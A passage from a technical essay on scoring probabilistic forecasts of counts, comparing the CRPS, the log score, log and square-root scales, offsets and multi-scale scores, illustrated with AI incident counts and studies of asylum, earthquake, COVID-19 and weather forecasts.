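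Dropping the 2 log σ term leaves the normalised squared error, ((y − μ)/σ)². This score is improper because a forecaster can push it towards zero by reporting a very large σ, but Moore and colleagues defend it as a diagnostic. Its average over many forecasts should be about 1. A higher average suggests overconfidence, and a lower one suggests excessive caution. For a single outcome of 40, the normalised squared error is 90 for the Poisson forecast and 8.2 for the geometric one.

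### When forecasters give only an expected count

Many published forecasts of counts are single numbers, and common error measures can mislead when applied to them. *Analyzing count data using a time series model* (2020) rejects squared, absolute and percentage errors for counts and recommends scoring the full distribution. This is sound advice when the forecast includes a distribution. When it is a single number, the best choice depends on the measure, because the mean minimizes expected squared error and the median minimizes expected absolute error. The median monthly count for the autonomous-vehicle incidents is zero, so a forecaster judged by absolute error should forecast zero every month.

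Percentage error is undefined when the actual count is zero, and otherwise it favors low forecasts. Suppose a forecaster considers 200 and 600 incidents equally likely. She minimizes her expected error by forecasting 200, which gives 33%, compared with 67% for a forecast of 400 and 100% for 600.

Two scoring rules can both reward forecasting the true mean and still rank models differently. In *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024) compared five models that forecast the expected number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in Italy over the next seven days, in each of 8,993 map cells. They used the squared error and the Poisson score, x − y log x, where x is the expected count and y is the observed count. The Poisson score is the log score of a Poisson distribution without the terms that depend only on y, but it rewards the true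 mean whatever the distribution. The LM model had the best squared error, while LRWA, a weighted average of three models, had the best Poisson score, at 2.69 against 2.71 for LM.

Each of these rules is a weighted total over users who act once the expected count passes some threshold θ. The squared error weights all thresholds equally, while the Poisson score uses the weight 1/θ, which emphasises small expected counts. This suits earthquakes, because almost every cell has none in almost every week, and it would also suit AI incidents broken down by company and month. But no rule of this kind can distinguish the example's Poisson and geometric forecasts, because both have a mean of 10.

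### Asylum applications: 57 models and four rules

Like AI incident counts, asylum application counts are volatile and occasionally surge. In *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models*, Zens and Bijak (2026) tested 57 models on monthly applications in the 27 EU countries, with 100 one-month-ahead forecasts per country. In every model the count is Poisson once the rate is known, but the rate drifts at random from month to month, so the full forecast is overdispersed. The models differ in how the rate drifts, for example in whether calm and turbulent periods alternate, and in how much countries share the same shocks.

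Zens and Bijak scored the forecasts with the log score, the CRPS (which for counts is the RPS) and two rules for the upper tail. The log score and the CRPS ranked the same model first in only 5 of the 27 countries. All four rules did so only in Bulgaria, the Netherlands and Slovenia. But many of the 57 models are closely related, and some of these disagreements may be due to tiny differences in score over 100 forecasts.

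The size of the improvements is more informative. Compared with a simple model without shared shocks or changing volatility, Zens and Bijak's best model for each country lowered the CRPS by about 10% on average and the pinball score of the 95% quantile by about 25%. In Denmark the CRPS improved by only 6.7%, but the log score improved by 0.58, which means the best model typically gave the actual count 1.8 times the probability that the simple model did. This would make sense if the simple model had given very low probabilities to a few outcomes, as the Poisson forecast did to a count of 40.

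### Checking calibration

Forecasts that are too narrow, too wide or too low can all score badly, so identifying the fault requires a separate check. For a continuous quantity, the standard check is to evaluate the forecast's cumulative distribution at each outcome. The resulting values, called probability integral transform (PIT) values, are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the forecasts are right. PIT values for counts cannot be spread evenly, even when the forecasts are right, because the cumulative distribution of a count rises in jumps.

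*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes a remedy, the randomised PIT, which picks a random point within the jump. At an outcome of 10, the Poisson forecast's cumulative probability jumps from 0.46 to 0.58, so the PIT value can fall anywhere between the two. At an outcome of 40, the geometric forecast gives a value of about 0.98, which is surprising but not absurd. A non-random version spreads each outcome evenly over its jump. *Association between respiratory hospital admissions and air quality in Portugal* uses this version, taking a U-shaped histogram of the values to indicate forecasts that are too narrow and a hump to indicate forecasts that are too wide. Both versions need dozens of outcomes, so yearly totals alone are not enough.

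The share of outcomes below a stated quantile needs adjusting too, since many counts may equal the quantile. Zens and Bijak count each tie as half an outcome below the quantile. By this measure, 49.0% of their outcomes fell below the median and 94.8% below the 95% quantile, close to the ideal 50% and 95%. But the adjustment fails for very low counts. For the autonomous-vehicle incidents, a perfect forecaster would forecast a median of zero, and only 28% of outcomes would count as below it.

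### A projection of AI incidents to 2030

In November 2025, a forecast of AI Incident Database totals won first place among more than 35 entries in a hackathon run by the AI safety organisations Apart Research and BlueDot Impact. The team wrote in its announcement, *AI Incident Forecasting*, that AI incidents could increase 6 to 11 times within five years.

The team fitted a Poisson regression to the yearly totals, with a change of trend in 2021 and more weight given to recent years. A separate model divided the totals among seven kinds of risk. Simulations then used a negative binomial process to add uncertainty about growth, so the final forecast is wider than a Poisson forecast would be. Its median rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, with a 90% interval for 2030 of about 1,250 to 2,500.

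The multiples of 6 and 11 come from dividing the ends of this interval by 215, the 2024 total in the project's table. The increase from the project's estimate for 2025 is about four- to eightfold.

The team tested the method by forecasting 2022, 2023 and 2024, each from the data for earlier years. The model's forecasts were 91, 120 and 204, and the totals in the project's data were 98, 149 and 215. Its mean absolute error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for a simple extrapolation of recent growth. But the simple method was closer in 2022 and 2023, and the model had the lower average error only because of 2024. All three of the model's forecasts were too low, and none was for more than a year ahead.

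The evidence for the intervals is weaker. The team adjusted the width of the 90% intervals until they contained all three outcomes, so the reported perfect coverage results from the fitting. Even without this fitting, three hits would be weak evidence of 90% coverage, because intervals that contain only 70% of outcomes would contain all three about a third of the time.

The team reported absolute and percentage errors, which cannot be used to test the headline range. An organiser could test it with the interval score, which for a 90% interval is the width plus 20 for every incident by which the count falls outside. If the database has 1,900 incidents for 2030, the project's interval will score 1,250. If it has 1,000, which is 250 below the interval, the score will be 1,250 + 20 × 250 = 6,250. A rival forecast of 500 to 2,500 would score 2,000 in both cases. With the simulated totals, an organiser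 could also calculate the RPS and use a smoothed log score to check whether the tails were wide enough.

Stanford HAI's 2025 count of 362 already allows a rough test. It is 60 above the project's median of 302. A Poisson forecast with a mean of 302 would get a log score of 9.5 on that count, and a negative binomial forecast with the same mean and φ = 20 would get 5.7. However, the two sources count incidents differently. For 2024, the project has 215 and Stanford HAI has 233. A fair test would need a 2025 count made with the project's method.

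Scoring each year up to 2030 would add five outcomes, but a single misjudged growth rate would make all of them wrong. If the errors were added up in incidents, the later years would also dominate the total, because a 10% error is 44 incidents in 2026 and 190 in 2030.

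## Choosing the scale on which a count is scored

Scoring errors by the number of incidents gives large counts the most influence, which can decide who wins. Suppose two forecasters predict two counts for the same month. Voice-cloning scams jump from 5 incidents to 20, and all other incidents total 600. Forecaster A predicted 5 and 600, while forecaster B predicted 20 and 500. A wins because A was off by 15 incidents in total and B by 100. If the score measured ratios, B would win easily, because A was off by a factor of four on the scams and B was never off by more than a factor of 1.2.

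In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (2023), Bosse, Abbott and colleagues propose a simple way to score ratios. The organiser takes the logarithm of both the forecast and the outcome, then applies the CRPS or the WIS as usual. With the CRPS, the score is CRPS(F_log, log y), where y is the outcome and F_log is the forecast distribution of its logarithm. The paper calls this scoring on the log scale (which is unrelated to the log score), as opposed to the natural scale, where the numbers are not transformed.

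If a forecast consists of samples, the organiser takes the logarithm of each one. The organiser can do the same with quantiles, because the logarithm keeps values in order. If 90% of the probability lies below 400, then 90% of the probability for the logarithm lies below log 400. This does not work for means, since the logarithm of an average is larger than the average of the logarithms. An organiser who has only a mean and a standard deviation must therefore assume a distribution before scoring on the log scale.

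### Relative errors and growth rates

For a point forecast m, the CRPS on the log scale is |log m − log y| = |log(m/y)|, which depends only on the ratio of forecast to outcome. When the ratio is close to 1, log(m/y) is approximately m/y − 1, the percentage error. For example, a forecast of 300 incidents for an outcome of 362 has a log error of 0.188. The miss of 62 incidents is 17.1% of the outcome, 20.7% of the forecast and 18.7% of the average of the two. Bosse and colleagues find that the last of these, the symmetric percentage error, stays closest to the log error. The two are still close when forecast and outcome differ by a factor of three, with a log error of 1.10 and a symmetric error of 1.00.

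The log error also avoids the ordinary percentage error's bias towards low forecasts. A forecast three times too high has the same log error as one three times too low. If a forecaster considers 200 and 600 incidents equally likely, every forecast from 200 to 600 has the same expected log error of 0.55.

Another way to read the log error is as an error about growth. Any positive quantity that starts at y₀ reaches y₀ exp(rt) after t years, where r is its average growth rate over the period. If a forecaster starts from the same y₀ but expects the rate s, her log error is

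|log(y₀ exp(st)) − log(y₀ exp(rt))| = t × |s − r|.

On the log scale, the starting value cancels, so the forecast error is the error in the growth rate multiplied by the number of years. Suppose incidents grow from 362 in 2025 at an average continuous rate of 0.3 a year, reaching 1,622 in 2030. Two forecasters expected rates of 0.2 and 0.4 and predicted 984 and 2,675. Both have a log error of 0.5. On the natural scale their errors are 638 and 1,052, so the error of the forecaster who overestimated growth is 1.65 times as large.

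Long-range forecasts still tend to get worse scores than short-range ones because of the factor t. An organiser can compare them by dividing each score by the forecast's length in years. The growth reading also requires an agreed starting value. If the editors of a database later add incidents to the base year, part of the log error comes from that revision and not from a misjudged growth rate.

### Evening out small and large counts

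Even perfect forecasts get worse scores on the natural scale when counts are large. If a forecaster reports the true distribution, her expected CRPS is half the average distance between two independent draws from it. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, this is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. The standard deviation of a count usually rises with its mean, so the expected CRPS usually does too.

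A suitable transformation can remove this dependence. Near the mean μ, a smooth function g stretches distances by its slope g'(μ), so the standard deviation of the transformed count is approximately g'(μ)σ. The right choice of g depends on how the variance grows:

- **With the square of the mean (σ² = cμ²):** The logarithm has slope 1/μ, so the transformed standard deviation is √c and the expected CRPS is about √(c/π), whatever the mean.
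- **In proportion to the mean (σ² = cμ):** The square root has slope 1/(2√μ), so the transformed standard deviation is √c/2 and the expected CRPS is about √c/(2√π). A Poisson count has c = 1, which gives 0.28.

Statisticians call these functions variance-stabilising transformations. Bosse and colleagues point out that the approximation works best when the distribution is narrow compared with its mean. The table below gives the expected CRPS of perfect forecasts for a category with 5 incidents a month and another with 500. The negative binomial counts have φ = 20, so their variance is μ + μ²/20.

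| Scale | Poisson, mean 5 | Poisson, mean 500 | Negative binomial, mean 5 | Negative binomial, mean 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1.2 | 12.6 | 1.4 | 64 |
| Square root | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| log(x + 1) | 0.23 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Taking the square root of the counts gives the two Poisson categories almost equal scores. For the negative binomial counts, which are more realistic for AI incidents, the large category scores 46 times as much as the small one on the natural scale and about half as much on the log scale. The logarithm overcorrects because the variance of small counts is closer to that of a Poisson distribution.

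Two categories with equal expected scores can still influence the ranking unequally, because rankings depend on the differences between forecasters. If everyone submits nearly the same forecast for one category, that category will hardly affect the ranking on any scale.

### Each scale weights the thresholds differently

The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, and changing the scale changes how much each threshold counts. Let g be a smooth increasing function. The CRPS of the transformed forecast is an integral over thresholds u on the new scale. Every such threshold equals g(x) for some threshold x on the old scale. The forecast probability that g(X) is at most g(x) is the same F(x) as before, and g(y) is at most g(x) exactly when y is at most x. Substituting u = g(x), and hence du = g'(x)dx, gives

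CRPS after g = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² g'(x) dx.

This is a threshold-weighted CRPS with weight g'(x), which is 1 on the natural scale, 1/(2√x) for the square root and 1/(x + 1) for log(x + 1). *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) credits the threshold-weighted CRPS to Matheson and Winkler (1976) and Gneiting and Ranjan (2011). *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) proves the converse, that scoring with a chosen weight is the same as applying the ordinary CRPS after a transformation whose slope is that weight.

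Forecast probabilities for counts change only at whole numbers, so the integral becomes a sum in which the threshold "at most k" has the weight g(k + 1) − g(k):

| Threshold | Natural scale | Square root | log(x + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| At most 10 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.087 |
| At most 100 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.0099 |
| At most 1,000 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.0010 |

On the log(x + 1) scale, forecasting whether there will be any incident counts 70 times as much as forecasting whether there will be more than 100. The natural scale rewards accuracy about each additional incident equally, so the thresholds between 200 and 400 together weigh twice as much as those between 100 and 200. On the square root scale they weigh 1.4 times as much. The log scale gives the two ranges about the same weight, so it rewards accuracy about each doubling.

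### The Poisson and geometric forecasts again

These weights can remove the advantage of a wide forecast when a count is unexpectedly high. Take the two forecasts of deepfake incidents with a mean of 10, one Poisson and one geometric. Bosse and colleagues use the same pair to show that the scale can change a ranking. These are the scores if the count turns out to be 20 or 40:

| Rule and scale | Poisson, outcome 20 | Geometric, outcome 20 | Poisson, outcome 40 | Geometric, outcome 40 |
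|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, natural scale | 8.2 | 7.7 | 28.2 | 25.2 |
| CRPS, square root | 1.07 | 1.12 | 2.92 | 2.73 |
| CRPS, log(x + 1) | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.190 | 1.197 |
| Log score, any scale | 6.3 | 4.3 | 28.2 | 6.2 |

When the outcome is 20, the geometric forecast scores better on the natural scale, and the Poisson forecast scores better on the square-root and log scales. When the outcome is 40, the geometric forecast scores better on the natural and square-root scales, and the two forecasts nearly tie on the log scale.

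The two forecasts tie on the log scale because it gives low thresholds more weight. At an outcome of 40, the thresholds below 11 add 1.5 incidents more to the geometric forecast's penalty than to the Poisson forecast's, because the geometric forecast gave low counts too much probability. The thresholds from 11 upwards add 4.5 incidents more to the Poisson forecast's penalty, because it gave high counts almost no probability. On the log scale, these differences become 0.22 and 0.21, which almost cancel.

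For outcomes above 40, the two forecasts remain within 0.01 of each other on the log scale, even if the count reaches 4,000. An organiser who wants to know which forecaster allowed for a jump would learn almost nothing from this comparison. However, this pair is an extreme case. Bosse and colleagues call their example "somewhat constructed" and report that in real data the scale seldom changes how models rank on a single forecast.

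### Zero counts and the offset

Zero has no logarithm, so for counts that can be zero the organiser adds an offset a and uses log(x + a). As a rule of thumb, Bosse and colleagues say the offset makes little difference once x exceeds 5a and a negligible one once x exceeds 50a. With a = 1, it changes the logarithm by 0.18 for a count of 5 and by 0.02 for a count of 50. The conventional offset of 1 therefore has a negligible effect on yearly totals in the hundreds, but it can matter for monthly counts for one company or one kind of harm.

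For these small counts, the offset a determines how heavily the score weights whether any incident happens. The threshold "at most 0" has weight log((1 + a)/a). With a = 0.001 this is 6.9, as much as the thresholds from 1 to 1,000 combined. With a = 1 it is 0.69, about as much as the thresholds 1 and 2 combined. With a = 10 it is 0.095, only slightly more than the 0.087 for the next threshold. As a grows further, log(x + a) becomes nearly linear over the range of the counts, and the forecasts' relative scores approach those on the natural scale.

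A small offset also penalises forecasts that give zero a substantial probability, because they become very wide on the log scale. An interval from 0 to 20 incidents is 1.3 times as wide as one from 5 to 20 on the natural scale. On the log scale, it is 2.4 times as wide with an offset of a = 1 and 1.6 times as wide with a = 10. Bosse and colleagues note that this penalty may be appropriate in an epidemic, where a forecast that includes zero cases may be unreasonable. For AI incidents, zero is often the most likely count. More than half of the months in the autonomous-vehicle data described earlier had no incidents. A larger offset is safer for such series.

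Bosse and colleagues suggest plotting average scores by location for several values of the offset a and choosing the one that gives small and large locations the desired influence. An organiser could do the same by category of incident, using data from before the exercise. An offset of 1 is easy to interpret for incident counts because it means one incident, whereas for a duration its meaning depends on the unit of time.

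### A test on COVID-19 forecasts

Bosse and colleagues tested how much the scale matters in practice by rescoring forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, calculating the WIS on the natural scale and after taking log(x + 1). Teams had submitted 23 quantiles for weekly cases and deaths, one to four weeks ahead, between March 2021 and December 2022. The comparison covered the seven models that had forecast both cases and deaths in 32 locations on at least 46 dates.

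On the natural scale, average scores rose with the size of the counts, so large countries and epidemic peaks dominated the result. On the log scale, scores were much more even across locations and between cases and deaths. Forecasts that kept rising after a wave had peaked scored badly on the natural scale, while forecasts that missed the start of a wave, when numbers were still low, scored badly on the log scale. A new kind of AI fraud that grows from 5 incidents a month to 50 would be similar to the start of a wave.

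For a single location and date, the models mostly kept their order when the scale changed. But the overall comparison, which averages over many forecasts, changed considerably, and more so for forecasts further ahead. The Hub's combined forecast ranked first on both scales. For cases, the ILM-EKF model and the Hub's baseline model moved the most. ILM-EKF did better on the log scale because that scale penalized its overestimates less, and the baseline did worse because it often assigned substantial probability to zero.

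These results come from seven models and one disease. Bosse and colleagues first removed about 13% of the observations as anomalies, along with a few wildly wrong forecasts (less than 0.2% for each model) that had an excessive influence on the average scores. They removed these forecasts to show the effect of the scale more clearly, and say that a regular evaluation should usually keep such forecasts.

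### Choosing a transformation from past forecasts

Bosse and colleagues also used the Hub data to estimate which transformation would even out the scores. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the scores on the natural scale:

log(WIS) = α + β × log(median forecast).

The logarithm suits scores that grow in proportion to the forecast (β = 1), and the square root suits scores that grow with the square root of the forecast (β = 0.5). The estimates of β ranged from 0.83 to 0.89 across cases, deaths and the four horizons, so the logarithm was the better choice, although it slightly overcorrects. For case forecasts two weeks ahead, β was 0.88, which implies that a forecast with a median of 100,000 would typically score about 3,200 times as much as one with a median of 10. After the square root, the larger forecast still scored more than 10 times as much. After the logarithm, the smaller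 forecast scored about twice as much as the larger one.

An organiser could use the same method for AI incidents:

1. Collect past forecasts for categories, companies or countries of very different sizes, with the median and the WIS or CRPS on the natural scale for each.
2. Fit the line separately for each forecast horizon.
3. Use the logarithm if β is near 1, the square root if it is near 0.5 and the natural scale if it is near 0. For values in between, the power x^(1 − β) would even out the scores.
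4. Rescore the past forecasts on the chosen scale and check that the scores no longer rise or fall with the median.
5. Announce the transformation before the next round opens.

Negative binomial counts with φ = 20 and means between 5 and 500 would give a β of about 0.83, close to the Hub's estimates. Such a value can result from an ordinary combination of Poisson variation in small counts and proportional errors in large ones.

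The method needs a lot of data. Suppose the medians are spread evenly, on the log scale, over a factor of 100, and the logarithms of individual scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of β would then be about 0.08 with 100 independent forecasts and 0.24 with 10. Ten forecasts would hardly be enough to distinguish the square root from the logarithm, so the yearly totals of one database are far from enough. Forecasts for the same month are not independent, because a change in reporting can affect all categories at once.

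Few AI incident exercises have an archive of this kind. An organiser can create one by fitting a simple model to each category, forecasting every past month from the data available before it, and scoring the results. The estimate will then reflect that model's errors, which may differ from those of human forecasters. The organiser also has to leave out forecasts with a median of zero, because zero has no logarithm, and this removes the smallest categories from the estimate.

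### What keeps the score proper

Transforming the count keeps the CRPS and the WIS proper if the transformation is chosen before the forecasts come in, because the forecasts are then scored on a different quantity, such as the logarithm of the count. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any proper rule. A strictly proper rule also remains strictly proper if the transformation always gives different values different results, as the logarithm and the square root do. The function max(x, t), which *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) uses to ignore thresholds below t, gives every value below t the same result, so two forecasts that differ only below t always get the same score.

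The transformation may use anything known when the forecasts are made. For example, an organiser may divide all forecasts and the outcome by last year's count, which turns the question into one about the growth factor. Dividing by the outcome can make the score improper, and Bosse and colleagues warn that dividing by the forecaster's own mean may too.

Taking the logarithm of the finished score, instead of scoring the logarithms, gives an improper rule. Bosse and colleagues demonstrate this with a quantity whose logarithm follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A forecaster who knows this distribution gets the best expected CRPS by reporting a standard deviation of 1, whether the CRPS is computed on the quantity or on its logarithm. If the organiser takes the logarithm of her CRPS, she does best by reporting 0.9, which overstates her confidence.

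The incentive is even worse with counts. A forecaster who puts all her probability on exactly 10 incidents gets a CRPS of 0 if the count is 10, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. If 10 has any chance of occurring, her expected score is minus infinity, which no honest forecast that spreads its probability can match. The logarithm is an increasing function, so these examples show that combining scores through increasing functions does not always preserve propriety, contrary to a passing remark by Pic and colleagues. The regression above also uses the logarithm of the WIS, but this is harmless because it only describes past scores and rewards no one.

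### Why the log score does not depend on the scale

The log score removes the need to choose a scale. For a count, the probability that log(X + 1) equals log 41 is the probability that X equals 40, so the score is the same on every scale. For a continuous quantity, a transformation g divides every forecast's density at the outcome y by the same slope, g'(y). Every log score therefore changes by log g'(y), and the differences between forecasters stay the same.

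Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, considers this a strong argument for the log score. He compares two forecasts of wind speed, then converts both to wind power, which grows with the cube of the speed. The forecast with the better CRPS changes at a speed of 11.5 on the speed scale and 11.9 on the power scale. Between those speeds, one forecast scores better for speed and the other for power, although the conversion doesn't change the information in either forecast. Du concludes that a rule with this property is questionable for decision support, and that evaluators should always include the log score.

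Cubing the speed gives each speed threshold x the weight 3x², so the power scale emphasises errors at high speeds. This suits someone selling electricity but may not suit someone checking a weather model. Scores on the speed and power scales measure different things, and the evaluator has to choose between them. The log score doesn't require this choice, but on any scale it gives no credit for probability placed near the outcome rather than on it.

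### When absolute numbers matter

The natural scale is the right one when each additional incident adds to the burden. Suppose every reported fraud takes an investigator a day. If the forecast for a category was 500 incidents and there are 1,000, the agency is 500 working days short. If the forecast for another was 5 and there are 10, it is 5 days short. The two errors are nearly equal on the log scale, but only the larger would leave a serious backlog. Bracher and colleagues defend the natural scale for epidemics on similar grounds, because it gives the most weight to the places and times with the most cases.

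The natural scale also gives a larger penalty for missing an increase than for missing a proportionally equal decrease. If the forecast was 350 incidents, outcomes of 1,050 and 117 are equally bad on the log scale, because each is off by a factor of three. On the natural scale, the errors are 700 and 233. An organiser who worries mainly about unexpected increases may prefer this. Natural-scale scores are also easier to explain, because they are in incidents and do not depend on an offset.

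The argument from harm is weaker for AI incidents than for hospital beds, because incidents differ so much in severity. The AI Incident Database counts a scam with 5,000 victims as one incident, so a category with many entries does not necessarily do the most damage. Small categories can also matter most to a regulator who wants early warning. Bosse and colleagues make this point about epidemics, where decision makers may care most about when low numbers begin to rise.

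They recommend reporting scores on both the log and natural scales, and mention a weighted sum of scores from several scales as another option. If a forecaster leads on only one scale, the categories and months behind the difference will usually show why. In the voice-cloning scam example, A did better on the large, stable count, and B noticed the new problem.

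## Scoring on several scales at once

A multi-scale score is a weighted sum of proper scores that gives an exercise a single ranking. The scores can cover several scales of value, such as the incident count and its logarithm, or several levels of aggregation, such as months and the whole year. Pic and colleagues state that the sum stays proper as long as no weight is negative. Forecasters who report their true beliefs minimise the expected value of each score, and therefore of the sum. The scores may have different units, but the organiser has to fix the weights in advance.

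### Adding natural-scale and log-scale scores

Suppose an organiser scores each forecast with the CRPS on the natural scale plus c times the CRPS on the log(x + 1) scale. The log scale gives threshold x the weight 1/(x + 1), so the sum is a single threshold-weighted CRPS:

∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² × (1 + c/(x + 1)) dx.

The two parts have equal weight at a count of c − 1. Below that count the log part dominates, and above it the natural part does. For whole numbers, the thresholds have these weights:

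| Threshold | c = 0 (natural scale only) | c = 10 | c = 100 | c = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0 | 1 | 7.9 | 70 | 694 |
| At most 10 | 1 | 1.9 | 9.7 | 88 |
| At most 100 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 11 |
| At most 1,000 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

With c = 100, moving a point forecast one incident closer to the outcome improves the score by about 6 when the count is near 20 and by about 1.2 when it is near 600.

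The choice of c can decide who wins. In the voice-cloning example, forecaster A missed the jump in scams and B underestimated all other incidents. A's errors add up to 15 incidents on the natural scale and 1.25 on the log scale, while B's add up to 100 and 0.18. A wins at c = 10, with a score of 28 to B's 102, but B wins at c = 100, with 118 to A's 140. They tie at c = 79.

The ranking of full distributions can also depend on c. When the outcome is 20, the Poisson and geometric forecasts with a mean of 10 tie at c = 5, with the geometric forecast scoring better at smaller values of c and the Poisson forecast at larger ones. When the outcome is 40, the geometric forecast scores better unless c is in the hundreds.

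An organiser can choose c by deciding at what count absolute errors should start to matter more than relative ones. Alternatively, the organiser can divide the average natural-scale score in past rounds by the average log-scale score, so that each part contributes about half of the total. If past scores averaged 30 incidents on the natural scale and 0.25 on the log scale, c would be 120. Using the current round's scores would make c depend on the outcomes, and the sum might no longer be proper. Choosing c after seeing the results would also let the organiser pick between A and B.

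Reporting the two scores separately, as Bosse and colleagues recommend, avoids the choice. Both scores reward the same report, so an honest forecaster faces no conflict. Even someone who submits only a point forecast should give the median on either scale. The sum is useful when there is a single prize, or when a modeller needs one number to minimise. An imperfect model cannot fit every threshold, so c determines which errors the fitting reduces first.

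### Months and the year

Monthly scores can miss a serious error in a forecast for the year. Suppose forecasters C and D both expect 20 incidents a month, with a 30% standard deviation in the underlying rate. C thinks that the same unknown rate applies all year, for example because it depends on how much attention the media pay to AI. D treats each month's rate as a separate draw. If counts are Poisson once the rate is known, their forecasts compare as follows:

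| | C: shared rate | D: independent months |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of one month | 20 + 6² = 56 | 20 + 6² = 56 |
| Standard deviation of one month | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Mean of the year | 240 | 240 |
| Variance of the year | 240 + 72² = 5,424 | 12 × 56 = 672 |
| Standard deviation of the year | 74 | 26 |

C and D submit the same twelve monthly distributions, so they always get the same monthly scores, but their scores on the yearly total differ. If C is right and both yearly forecasts are roughly bell-shaped, C's CRPS for the total averages 42 incidents and D's averages 48, and D's log score is worse by 2.5 on average.

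One year is still weak evidence. D gets the better CRPS whenever the total falls within about 38 of 240, which happens in roughly four years out of ten even if C is right.

The differences between months provide more evidence. C expects the squared difference between two months to average 40, while D expects 112. The variogram score, one of the rules that Pic and colleagues review, makes such comparisons for every pair of months. In its simplest form it is

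Σ (E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|² − |yᵢ − yⱼ|²)²,

where the sum runs over pairs of months i and j. A year has 66 pairs, although they are not independent. The variogram score does not penalise a forecaster who is too high by the same amount every month, so it has to accompany other scores.

Another option is the energy score, which replaces the distances in the CRPS with distances between whole vectors of twelve counts. It is strictly proper, but Pic and colleagues cite simulation studies in which it was only weakly sensitive to errors in how the components vary together.

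A score on the yearly total also helps forecasters who foresee a surge but get the month wrong. Suppose one forecaster predicts 50 extra incidents in March, another predicts no surge, and the 50 incidents come in April. The first forecaster's monthly absolute errors add up to 100, with 50 in March and 50 in April, while the second's add up to 50. Meteorologists call this the double-penalty effect. On the yearly total, the first has no error and the second is off by 50. Adding the yearly error to the monthly errors with a weight of 1 makes them tie, and a larger weight puts the first ahead.

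The same reasoning applies to incident categories. More media attention can raise the counts in many categories together, which makes the total more uncertain than it would be if the categories were independent. If editors move incidents from one category to another, the resulting errors in the category counts cancel in the total.

Separate monthly distributions do not determine the distribution of the yearly total, so the organiser must either ask for the total as well or ask for simulated years with twelve monthly counts each. Simulated years are better because the organiser can add up any group of months, and the resulting forecasts cannot contradict each other.

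The levels also need weights. An honest forecaster in C's position expects a CRPS of about 4.2 for each month (51 for all twelve) and 42 for the annual total. With equal weights, the annual total contributes about 45% of the combined score.

### Multi-scale scores in weather forecasting

Weather models that learn from data have a similar problem. The usual training score applies the CRPS at each point of a map separately, so it does not measure whether neighboring points vary together. Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025), in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, tested a remedy at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They smooth the forecast maps and the actual map, then compute the CRPS once on the smoothed maps and once on what the smoothing removed. The training score is a weighted sum of the two. For incident counts, this would mean scoring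 the yearly average and each month's departure from it.

In a simulation with waves of random phase, the ordinary score was the same whatever wavelength the forecasts had, while a three-scale score identified the correct wavelength. Two versions of a real model, AIFS-CRPS, were then trained, one with the ordinary score and one with a two-scale score. Each produced eight-member forecasts for every day of 2019. Their skill was nearly identical, but the version trained with the ordinary score had too much small-scale variation. Training with the two-scale score brought this variation closer to the reference data, especially for smooth pressure patterns.

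A follow-up paper, *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026), compared twelve training scores by how realistic the variation in the forecasts was. The ordinary CRPS and an energy score for the whole map both did poorly at small scales, and every version that took scale into account did better. The weights mattered at least as much as the method. For example, scores based on decomposing the maps into waves only partly improved the small scales until the experimenters gave different wavelengths different weights. The results then looked much like those of the smoothing method.

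They call the study preliminary. It used small models, coarse maps, short training and rough estimates for the weights. Both studies also used scores to train models on decades of weather data, not to rank forecasters. An AI exercise with one yearly total has no comparable way to tune its weights. Two findings still apply. Errors about how quantities vary together can remain hidden when the ordinary scores look equally good, and adding a second level does little unless its weight is large enough.

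### Pooling questions of different sizes

An exercise may also combine separate questions whose answers differ greatly in size or have different units, such as incidents, dollars and hours. For positive quantities, scoring logarithms keeps the largest numbers from dominating the average. Bolin and Wallin (2023) proposed another solution, the scaled CRPS:

E|X − y| / E|X − X'| + ½ log E|X − X'|.

The first term measures the error relative to the forecast's own spread, and the second penalises a wide spread. To see that the rule is proper, write D for the forecast's E|X − X'| and D* for the same quantity under the true distribution. Because the CRPS is proper, the average distance between a forecast draw and the outcome is at least ½(D + D*). The expected scaled CRPS is therefore at least

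½ + D*/(2D) + ½ log D.

This is lowest at D = D*, and the true distribution reaches that minimum.

Under the scaled CRPS, multiplying all numbers by 1,000 adds the same constant to every forecaster's score, so the choice of unit does not affect the ranking. The penalty for missing by a given number of standard deviations also no longer depends on the size of the quantity. Suppose a forecaster predicts two bell-shaped quantities with standard deviations of 5 and 50, and her mean is off by one standard deviation in each. Those errors worsen her expected CRPS by 1.4 and 14, but her expected scaled CRPS by 0.24 in both cases.

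The scaled CRPS can be extreme for rare events. If a forecaster gives 99% to zero incidents and 1% to one, and five occur, her CRPS is 5.0 but her scaled CRPS is 250. A point forecast has zero spread, so its scaled CRPS is undefined. These problems make the scaled CRPS a poor choice for monthly counts of rare incidents.

A simpler method is to divide each CRPS by last year's count or by the average year-to-year change in past counts. Both are known in advance, so the score stays proper. But a category that grows quickly can still dominate the total. If its count rises from 5 to 50, a forecaster who expected no change has an error of 45/5 = 9 when scaled by last year's count, as much as she would get from 18 categories in which she was off by half of last year's count.

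### Skill scores against a baseline

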